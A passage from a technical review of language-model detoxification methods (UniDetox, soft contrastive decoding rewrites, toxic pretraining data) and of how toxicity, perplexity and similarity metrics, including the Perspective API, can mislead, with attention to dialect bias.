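$$s(x) \approx (\theta_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{toxic}}) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which a training step on $x$ moves the weights, so training on high-scoring texts moves the model away from its toxic copy. This argument applies only to GPT-2 XL, because the weights of Llama and OPT don't correspond to GPT-2's. Experiments show that the text also works on those models.

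The training set is 640 texts of up to 256 tokens. The table shows toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts, with output perplexity in parentheses. The "plain samples" are GPT-2 XL output generated without the toxic copy.

| Model | Untrained | Plain samples | UniDetox, lower learning rate | UniDetox, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 53% (17.3) | 48% (15.7) | 46% (15.2) | 40% (10.4) |
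| OPT-6.7B | 78% (17.3) | 61% (21.4) | 55% (16.6) | 28% (10.6) |
| Falcon-7B | 60% (10.7) | 46% (17.2) | 42% (31.6) | 33% (7.9) |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% (8.6) | 57% (8.4) | 55% (9.0) | 29% (7.7) |

At the higher learning rate, perplexity fell along with toxicity. The Perspective API shows the same pattern as Detoxify, the classifier behind these figures.

It's much less clear that the contrast causes the drop in toxicity. At the lower learning rate, plain samples achieved most of UniDetox's reduction on every model except Llama, whose toxicity hardly changed with either method. On OPT, for example, they achieved 17 of the 23 points, even though UniDetox trained for more than twice as many steps. Lu and colleagues didn't try plain samples at the higher rate, so it's unknown how much the contrast contributed to the larger reductions there.

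The models may also have memorized some of the text. At the higher rate, training took 3,000 steps of eight texts each, or about 37 passes over the 640 texts. Given the same prompt about bisexuality, GPT-2 XL and OPT both attributed the claim to a study in the "Journal of Sexual Health", in the same 17 words. They also shared a second 17-word continuation. Two different models are unlikely to have produced the same continuations by chance, though the paper may have printed them twice by mistake. Memorized phrases would also help explain why perplexity and diversity both fell. Falcon's Dist-2, for instance, dropped from 0.43 to 0.23.

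Training on GPT-2's text works particularly badly for a model that already has chat training. At the lower learning rate, it raised Llama 2 7B Chat's toxicity probability from 39% to 44% and its perplexity from 3.8 to 14.6.

### Rewriting a corpus with soft contrastive decoding

UniDetox generates new text from scratch. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues instead rewrite existing toxic text, taken from the same hate speech collection that Lu and colleagues used. Their method has three parts:

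1. A prompt asks Qwen2.5 3B to turn a toxic text into an acceptable one.
2. As Qwen writes, soft contrastive decoding (SoCD) suppresses tokens favored by a toxic model, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen fine-tuned on the hateful text.
3. Qwen writes three versions at each of six sampling temperatures. The version with the best average of non-toxicity and embedding similarity to the source replaces the original.

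The decoding rule works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each position, let $\delta$ be the distance between the two models' probability distributions. It determines the strength of the intervention, $\alpha$, and the number of tokens affected, $k$, out of a vocabulary of $V$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}, \qquad k = \alpha V$$

(Shao and colleagues keep $k$ between 10 and half the vocabulary.) The rule then selects the $k$ tokens that the toxic model favors most relative to the base model, and lowers their logits:

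$$s'(i) = s_{\text{base}}(i) - \alpha\,|s_{\text{toxic}}(i)|$$

All other logits stay the same. Suppose $\delta = 0.5$, so $\alpha \approx 0.29$. If Qwen gives "garbage" a logit of 12 and "bad" a logit of 11, "garbage" is 2.7 times as likely as "bad". If the toxic model favors "garbage" and gives it a logit of 15, the new logit for "garbage" is about 7.7, which makes "bad" 28 times as likely as "garbage". When the two models' predictions are almost identical, $\alpha$ is close to zero and Qwen's output barely changes.

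The method is "soft" because every token remains possible, whereas a cutoff like the one in UniDetox excludes most of the vocabulary. It isn't very selective, though. Qwen's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so $k$ in this example is over 40,000. The absolute value is also odd, because adding the same constant to all of the toxic model's logits changes the penalty but not the model's probabilities.

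Rewriting made the corpus's vocabulary slightly narrower and its phrasing slightly more varied. Dist-1 fell from 0.051 to 0.045, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the loss of rare insults and nonstandard spellings. Dist-2 rose from 0.380 to 0.389 and Dist-3 from 0.724 to 0.742. The average text grew from 34.0 to 35.6 tokens, so the method does more than delete the offensive parts.

### What the rewritten corpus does to a model

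Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 640 of the rewritten texts and tested them on ToxiGen prompts. The arrows show values before and after training.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54% → 18% | 17.5 → 21.5 | 0.26 → 0.16 | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.46 → 0.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% → 16% | 7.5 → 18.4 | 0.25 → 0.15 | 0.41 → 0.21 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
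| OPT-6.7B | 79% → 16% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 0.25 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.25 | 0.45 → 0.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 59% → 13% | 10.7 → 25.0 | 0.26 → 0.15 | 0.43 → 0.21 | 0.46 → 0.21 |

Toxicity fell by two thirds or more on every model. The paper's abstract gives a drop from 0.42 to 0.18 for GPT-2 XL, where 0.42 is the score of the best rival method, not of the untrained model. In the same test, UniDetox left toxicity probability between 26% and 42%. On the newer Qwen2.5 7B, UniDetox only reduced it from 39% to 38%, while training on the rewritten corpus reduced it to 20%.

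Generation quality fell more than with UniDetox. Perplexity more than doubled for Llama and Falcon, and Dist-2 fell by 40% or more on all four models. The models' output became less diverse even though the corpus itself had become richer in two-word and three-word sequences. Dist-n for the corpus is measured across texts on many subjects, whereas Dist-n for a model is measured across 25 continuations of one prompt, so a varied corpus can still teach a model to respond to a given prompt in much the same way each time.

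The share of GPT-2 XL's continuations with ten tokens or fewer, including empty ones, also rose from 4.6% to 9.1%. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model hasn't collapsed, which seems right, since most continuations were still of normal length. They acknowledge that text quality suffered and that they did no systematic human evaluation.

As with UniDetox, the contrast explains only part of the result. For GPT-2 XL, training on rewrites made with the prompt alone left toxicity probability at 48%, and adding SoCD lowered it to 26%. For the three larger models, the prompt alone was enough to reach 18% to 25%, close to the 13% to 16% in the table. Ordinary contrastive decoding matched SoCD on Llama (15%), with lower perplexity but slightly less diversity. When Shao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen as the rewriter, contrastive decoding made almost no difference.

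A sufficiently capable rewriter may therefore not need a toxic model. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) prompted Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously abusive section of the forum 4chan. The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 of conversations that Gemini wrote from scratch. The rewritten messages overlapped with one another about as little as the originals did, and far less than Gemini's own conversations. A smaller Gemini model trained on them correctly answered 92% of questions about facts in the original messages. But the main results don't include the toxicity of that model's output, so they support prompted rewriting more as a way to clean data than as a way to detoxify a model.

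Better decoding also can't prevent rewrites that keep a harmful claim in polite wording, as some of SRD's do. One of Shao and colleagues' rewrites removes an antisemitic slur but keeps the claim that Jews have taken control. Training on rewrites like this could teach a model to express prejudice politely. Other rewrites lose the original meaning, such as one that turns a wish to stab a family into a wish to "intervene harshly".

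### What the toxic half adds

These results show that a model can become much less toxic without any toxic text in its training loss. The ordinary loss reaches its minimum of zero when the clean text has a probability of one, so training can't keep lowering it by pushing some other text's log-probability down forever, which is an advantage of leaving toxic text out. The danger is that the model memorizes the clean texts, which is more likely with only 640 of them and dozens of passes.

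Clean text is also easy to reuse, because models with any vocabulary or architecture can train on it. Lu and colleagues needed only one toxic model to detoxify four models, and spent about two and a half GPU hours on it. DExperts needs a toxic version of every model it detoxifies, and took 23.5 hours for the same four. Reusability is less of an advantage over DPO, because researchers have also reused Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 pairs on many other models.

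Clean text doesn't directly show a model what to avoid. Gehman and colleagues suggest that toxic examples may be especially salient to a model and therefore harder to unlearn, which could explain why so much toxicity remained after their further training on clean web text. The choice of clean text evidently matters too, since training on Klein and Nabi's neutral paraphrases alone made Mistral more toxic. Shao and colleagues' rewrites may work better than UniDetox's text because they cover the same subjects as the hateful originals, and so show the model what to write when it might otherwise produce abuse, but nobody has tested this directly.

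There is also a case for showing a model toxic text much earlier. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan text, then applied several detoxification methods. The scores below measure toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, from 0 to 100.

| Detoxification method | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
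|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Strong steering of activations | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Training with 4chan text made the model more toxic before detoxification but easier to detoxify. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that the text gives the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later methods can suppress. Linear probes detected toxicity slightly more accurately in a model trained with 4chan text. Strong steering reduced that model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's, but with DPO the difference was negligible. If the result holds for larger models, replacing every toxic text in a pretraining corpus with a clean rewrite could make the remaining toxicity harder to remove.

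A developer can also keep both versions. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web text with added context, producing 100 billion tokens, and marked unsafe passages with a special tag. During generation, their model avoids continuations that make the tag likely. Together with training on refusals, these steps reduced the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. The result concerns dangerous requests more than insults and doesn't isolate the effect of the tag.

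None of these studies compares DPO on pairs of toxic and rewritten texts with ordinary fine-tuning on the same rewrites alone. The 4chan text helped DPO far more than it helped ordinary fine-tuning, but the two used different general-purpose datasets. *Large Language Model Detoxification* reports that DPO reduced toxicity more than instruction tuning, again with a separate dataset for each. Shao and colleagues' data would allow a direct comparison, because each rewrite comes with its toxic original. Training with DPO on the same 640 texts, with the originals as the rejected half of each pair, would show how much the toxic text helps and how much it reduces fluency and diversity.

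## What toxicity, fluency and similarity scores miss

All the comparisons so far are based on automatic scores for toxicity, fluency and similarity. Each kind of score can hide damage to a model or exaggerate an improvement.

### Grading with the classifier that chose the data

Several studies used the same classifier to select training texts and to score the trained models. DivDetox, for example, used the Perspective API for both. If a classifier wrongly treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, harmless sentences about gay people end up among the rejected texts, and training makes the model avoid the subject. The same classifier then counts this avoidance as a drop in toxicity.

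Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found this circularity at several stages. Researchers used Perspective's scores to filter training text, label data for new classifiers and detoxification methods, and evaluate the resulting models.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) suggests how much a method can gain from being evaluated with the same classifier it optimizes against. Its method, TIDE, leaves the model's weights unchanged and gradually adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt until Perspective scores the continuation below 0.5. The paper compares TIDE with RAD, an earlier method that uses a reward model to steer the choice of each token. On GPT-2 Large, at almost the same perplexity, the average maximum toxicity was 0.156 with TIDE and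 0.209 with RAD. Rescoring the same continuations with Detoxify gave 0.114 and 0.121, which cut TIDE's lead from 25% to 6%. On Qwen3 4B, TIDE kept a large lead under Detoxify (0.091 against 0.237), so fitting Perspective can't explain all of its advantage.

Detoxify isn't a fully independent check on Perspective either. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its training data comes from three competitions run by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. The two classifiers may therefore agree because they make the same mistakes.

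Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared Perspective's scores with human judgments. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text, with and without the documents that Perspective scored as toxic. They also tried PPLM and a filter that rejected toxic outputs. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per version. On average, the methods reduced toxicity as measured by both Perspective and the human raters. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

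These methods are older than DPO, but the problem should affect any model that Perspective already rates as nearly clean. For example, DPO and DivDetox both reduced Pythia-1.4B's toxicity probability to below 2%. Without human readers, it's hard to tell how much of the remaining difference between them is real.

### Scores that ignore the prompt

Perspective scores each text by itself. If a prompt claims that people from some country are all criminals and the model continues with "Yes, everyone knows that", the continuation would probably get a low toxicity score because it contains nothing rude. Hartmann and colleagues also cite research in which Perspective treated counterspeech (replies that challenge hate) as hateful. A model could therefore get a better score for agreeing politely with a hateful prompt than for objecting strongly to it.

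Scoring the prompt and continuation together would let a hateful prompt raise the score of any reply, even one that objects to it. Welbl and colleagues instead showed raters both texts and asked whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. Llama Guard 2 also uses the prompt, but its classification depends on its own list of harms.

The usual limit of 20 tokens makes the problem worse. Welbl and colleagues found that a 20-token continuation can be too short to judge, and that the cutoff can split a word and leave a fragment that looks like a swear word. Perspective's scores tended to match the human ratings better on longer continuations.

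### A scale that changes and is about to disappear

Perspective is still available in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists December 31 as the last day of service and offers users no direct help in moving to another tool.

Perspective API's scores have changed because Jigsaw has retrained the model several times, often without telling users. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text hadn't changed (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). They also rescored the outputs of 37 models from HELM, a public benchmark, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

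Detoxification results changed as well. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity was 33.2% in the published paper, but 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later. That difference is larger than many of the differences between competing methods, so a new method can look better than an old one just because it was scored more recently. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided this by rerunning and rescoring every method in their comparison.

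Studies that still select "toxic" prompts by their 2020 labels include thousands that the newer version of Perspective scores as non-toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than they would if the same version had scored both the prompts and the continuations.

The scale isn't consistent between languages either. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 17 languages, toxicity that Perspective can't detect in a language is missing from the figures both before and after training.

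To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to look up those scores, but they won't be able to score a new model's output on the same scale. To compare it with an older model's, they will have to score both outputs with another classifier, which is possible only if the older study published its outputs.

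### African American English and mentions of minorities

A classifier's errors can affect some groups more than others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes 2019 work which found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the bias came from the annotators, who called fewer of these tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect.

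Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether detoxified models inherit this bias. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium:

- further training on non-toxic comments;
- PPLM;
- GeDi, which combines the model's token probabilities with those of a smaller model;
- generating ten outputs and keeping the least toxic.

They then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African American English, on versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and on 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mentioned minorities. Perplexity rose most on the African American English tweets and those that mentioned minorities. With PPLM, for example, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Ordinary GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as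 on the white-aligned versions. With GeDi at its strongest setting, it was nearly 400 times as high.

Crowd workers compared continuations from the original and detoxified models for 100 prompts, half of them in African American English. For that half, the detoxified models wrote worse continuations and often changed the subject. Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the training labels rather than to any one method.

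Welbl and colleagues similarly found that their filtered models' loss rose more on African American English than on white-aligned English. But the automatic scores exaggerated the difference in toxicity between continuations of prompts in the two dialects. With the most strictly filtered model, Perspective flagged at least one toxic continuation for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of white-aligned prompts. Human raters found about equally little toxicity after both kinds of prompt (average scores of 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors about as large).

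None of these methods trained a model on pairs, so the results don't carry over directly, but a link is plausible. Lee and colleagues used PPLM to write the toxic half of their pairs, with a probe trained on Jigsaw comments. If that probe also responds to the names of minorities, the rejected texts will mention minorities more often than the chosen ones, and DPO will teach the model to avoid mentioning them. Counting those names in the two halves of the published pairs would show whether this happened.

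### Dialect and identity after preference training

Nobody appears to have repeated Xu and colleagues' test on models trained with toxicity pairs. The closest evidence comes from models trained on general preferences.

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) studied 16 versions of Pythia and Llama. The models continued sentences such as "Alex came out as genderfluid and", and a classifier judged whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often continuations were judged negative for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than for people with a binary gender identity. The DPO data was meant to make models helpful and harmless.

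| Model | Original | DPO only | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |

DPO alone narrowed the gap for both Pythia models, barely changed it for Llama 7B and more than doubled it for Llama 13B. With ordinary fine-tuning first, the final gap was wider than the original in three of the four models, though in Llama 13B most of the increase came from the ordinary fine-tuning. The results show that training for harmlessness doesn't reliably remove this bias, but not that preference training always makes it worse.

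Reward models, which often rank the texts in preference pairs, give similarly mixed results. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them, including some trained with DPO. When a program translated the prompts and answers into African American English, the models picked the preferred answer four percentage points less often on average. All 17 also gave the translated answers lower scores. On texts that people had written, however, only six models scored the mainstream version clearly higher, while nine scored the African American English version clearly higher. The program's translations may have sounded unnatural, which would explain part of the difference.

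Dialect bias may also depend on whether a judge model compares texts or rates them one at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger bias when models compare two texts, which is a common way to make preference pairs. Current models also still treat the dialects differently in simpler tasks. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models labeled the sentiment of posts in both dialects, and the label changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of the posts, depending on the model. The analysis left out posts whose label also changed between two African American English versions, so translation errors are unlikely to be the main cause.

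### Perplexity measures predictability

Because perplexity measures only predictability, repetitive text can score well. Saglam and Kalogerias's results for unmodified GPT-2 Large suggest how large this effect can be. With the same prompts, its output perplexity fell from 7.66 at a sampling temperature of 1.0 to 4.13 at 0.1, where text tends to be more repetitive. A detoxified model that has become more repetitive can therefore appear more fluent.

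The result also depends on the scoring model. Saglam and Kalogerias scored the output of four unmodified models twice, first with a larger model from the same family and then with Qwen3 14B.

| Model | Scored by its own family | Scored by Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.36 | 5.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.54 | 4.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.13 | 5.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.28 | 4.09 |

Gemma goes from first place to last, and Qwen from last to first. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that a shared scorer gives better scores to models from its own family and that Llama is more fluent than Qwen. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second isn't, because the scores in the first column come from four models that split text into tokens differently. Those scores would also rank GPT-2 Large, from 2019, as more fluent than Qwen3. Either kind of scorer can be useful for comparing one model before and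 after training, but neither can reliably rank models from different families.

A separate fluency rating can show damage that perplexity misses. The experiments in *CausalDetox* steer a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. With an earlier steering method, Qwen 7B's perplexity on ToxiGen prompts rose by only 3%, from 9.53 to 9.82, but GPT-4o-mini's fluency rating fell from 1.58 to 1.14 out of 2. In another test, strongly steered versions of Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B had nearly the same perplexity (21.9 and 20.9), but Llama's fluency was 0.79 and Vicuna's was 1.58. The worst failure did show up in perplexity. One setting lowered Mistral's toxicity to 0.05, but its perplexity was 72 and its fluency was 0.30.

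Perplexity on a reference corpus such as Wikipedia says even less about what a model writes. Welbl and colleagues show why, using the example of an output filter. Suppose the filter accepts text $x$ with probability $a(x)$, which is never below $\epsilon$, and accepts a share $Z$ of all outputs. The filtered model's probability for $x$ is

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{Z} \ge \epsilon\, p(x)$$

because $Z$ is at most 1. For a text of $n$ tokens, the average loss per token therefore rises by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. If the filter rejects 99% of the texts about women, then $\epsilon = 0.01$, and the loss on a 100-token text about women rises by at most 0.046. That is an increase in perplexity of less than 5%, even though the model now produces hardly any such texts. The proof covers only filtering, but Welbl and colleagues have similar concerns about fine-tuning. A large rise in perplexity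 on text about a group is a warning sign, but a small one doesn't show that the model still writes about that group normally.

### Similarity of wording, subject and meaning

A model can score high on similarity by copying its toxic input, as Klein and Nabi's model trained only on neutral text did. For rewriters, the joint score J is low for such copies, but it can be high for a polite sentence that makes the opposite claim. Suppose a rewriter turns "This stupid plan will fail" into "This plan will succeed". The two sentences share a subject and most of their words, so an embedding model could easily give them a similarity of 0.8. With perfect scores for non-toxicity and fluency, J would also be 0.8, well above the 0.66 that human rewrites scored in ParaDetox.

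Similarity can also fall when the meaning stays the same. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used a recent embedding model to measure how changes to a tweet affected its similarity to the original. Versions of the same tweet in African American English and standard English had an average similarity of 0.92, but changing only the capitalization gave scores between 0.70 and 0.79. With this model, a rewriter would lose similarity just by putting an all-capitals message into ordinary text. Pairs of unrelated documents averaged 0.41, so a score of 0.4 need not mean that a rewrite has kept 40% of the original's meaning.

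Human ratings in *DetoxLLM* (2024) suggest that SIM undervalues free rewrites. Four English speakers graded rewrites of 200 texts, from A to D, on whether they were non-toxic and kept the original meaning. DetoxLLM got an A or B for 67.5% of the texts that could be detoxified, compared with 40.6% for the ParaDetox model. Yet on similar data, Yu and colleagues had measured a much lower SIM for DetoxLLM than for the BART model trained on ParaDetox. DetoxLLM's low SIM therefore doesn't mean that most of its rewrites lost the original meaning.

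### Checks that would expose these faults

A small set of additional checks would expose most of these problems.

| Fault | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier selects the data and grades the model | Rescore all outputs on the same day with a classifier trained on different labels | The improvement shrinks or disappears |
| False alarms, and agreement with hateful prompts | Have people read a sample of outputs together with their prompts | Readers disagree with the classifier |
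| Damage to dialects or to text about minorities | Test matched tweets in two dialects and harmless prompts that name different groups | Quality falls more for one group |
| Repetitive or broken text with normal perplexity | Use the same scoring model before and after training, and add Dist-n and a fluency rating | The measures move in different directions |
| Copied or reversed meaning | Measure overlap with the input, and ask readers whether the output contradicts it | High similarity with copying or contradiction |
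| Chosen text becoming less likely | Record its log-probability during DPO | It falls below its starting value |

Human evaluations need large samples to detect small differences in toxicity. In the human evaluation for *CausalDetox*, two people rated 60 outputs per method, and average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a difference equivalent to about three outputs. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, a random sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. A sample of that size can confirm a large improvement but can't separate two good methods.

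A random sample from a model that is rarely toxic would be mostly harmless, so Welbl and colleagues chose extra outputs with high Perspective scores and adjusted the averages to compensate. This finds false alarms efficiently, but the sample must also include enough low-scoring outputs to reveal toxic text the classifier missed. The dialect test requires no new data, since Mire and colleagues used an existing set of 2,019 tweets in African American English with human translations. The people who read the test's texts should include speakers of the dialect, because others may repeat the labeling errors that caused the problem.
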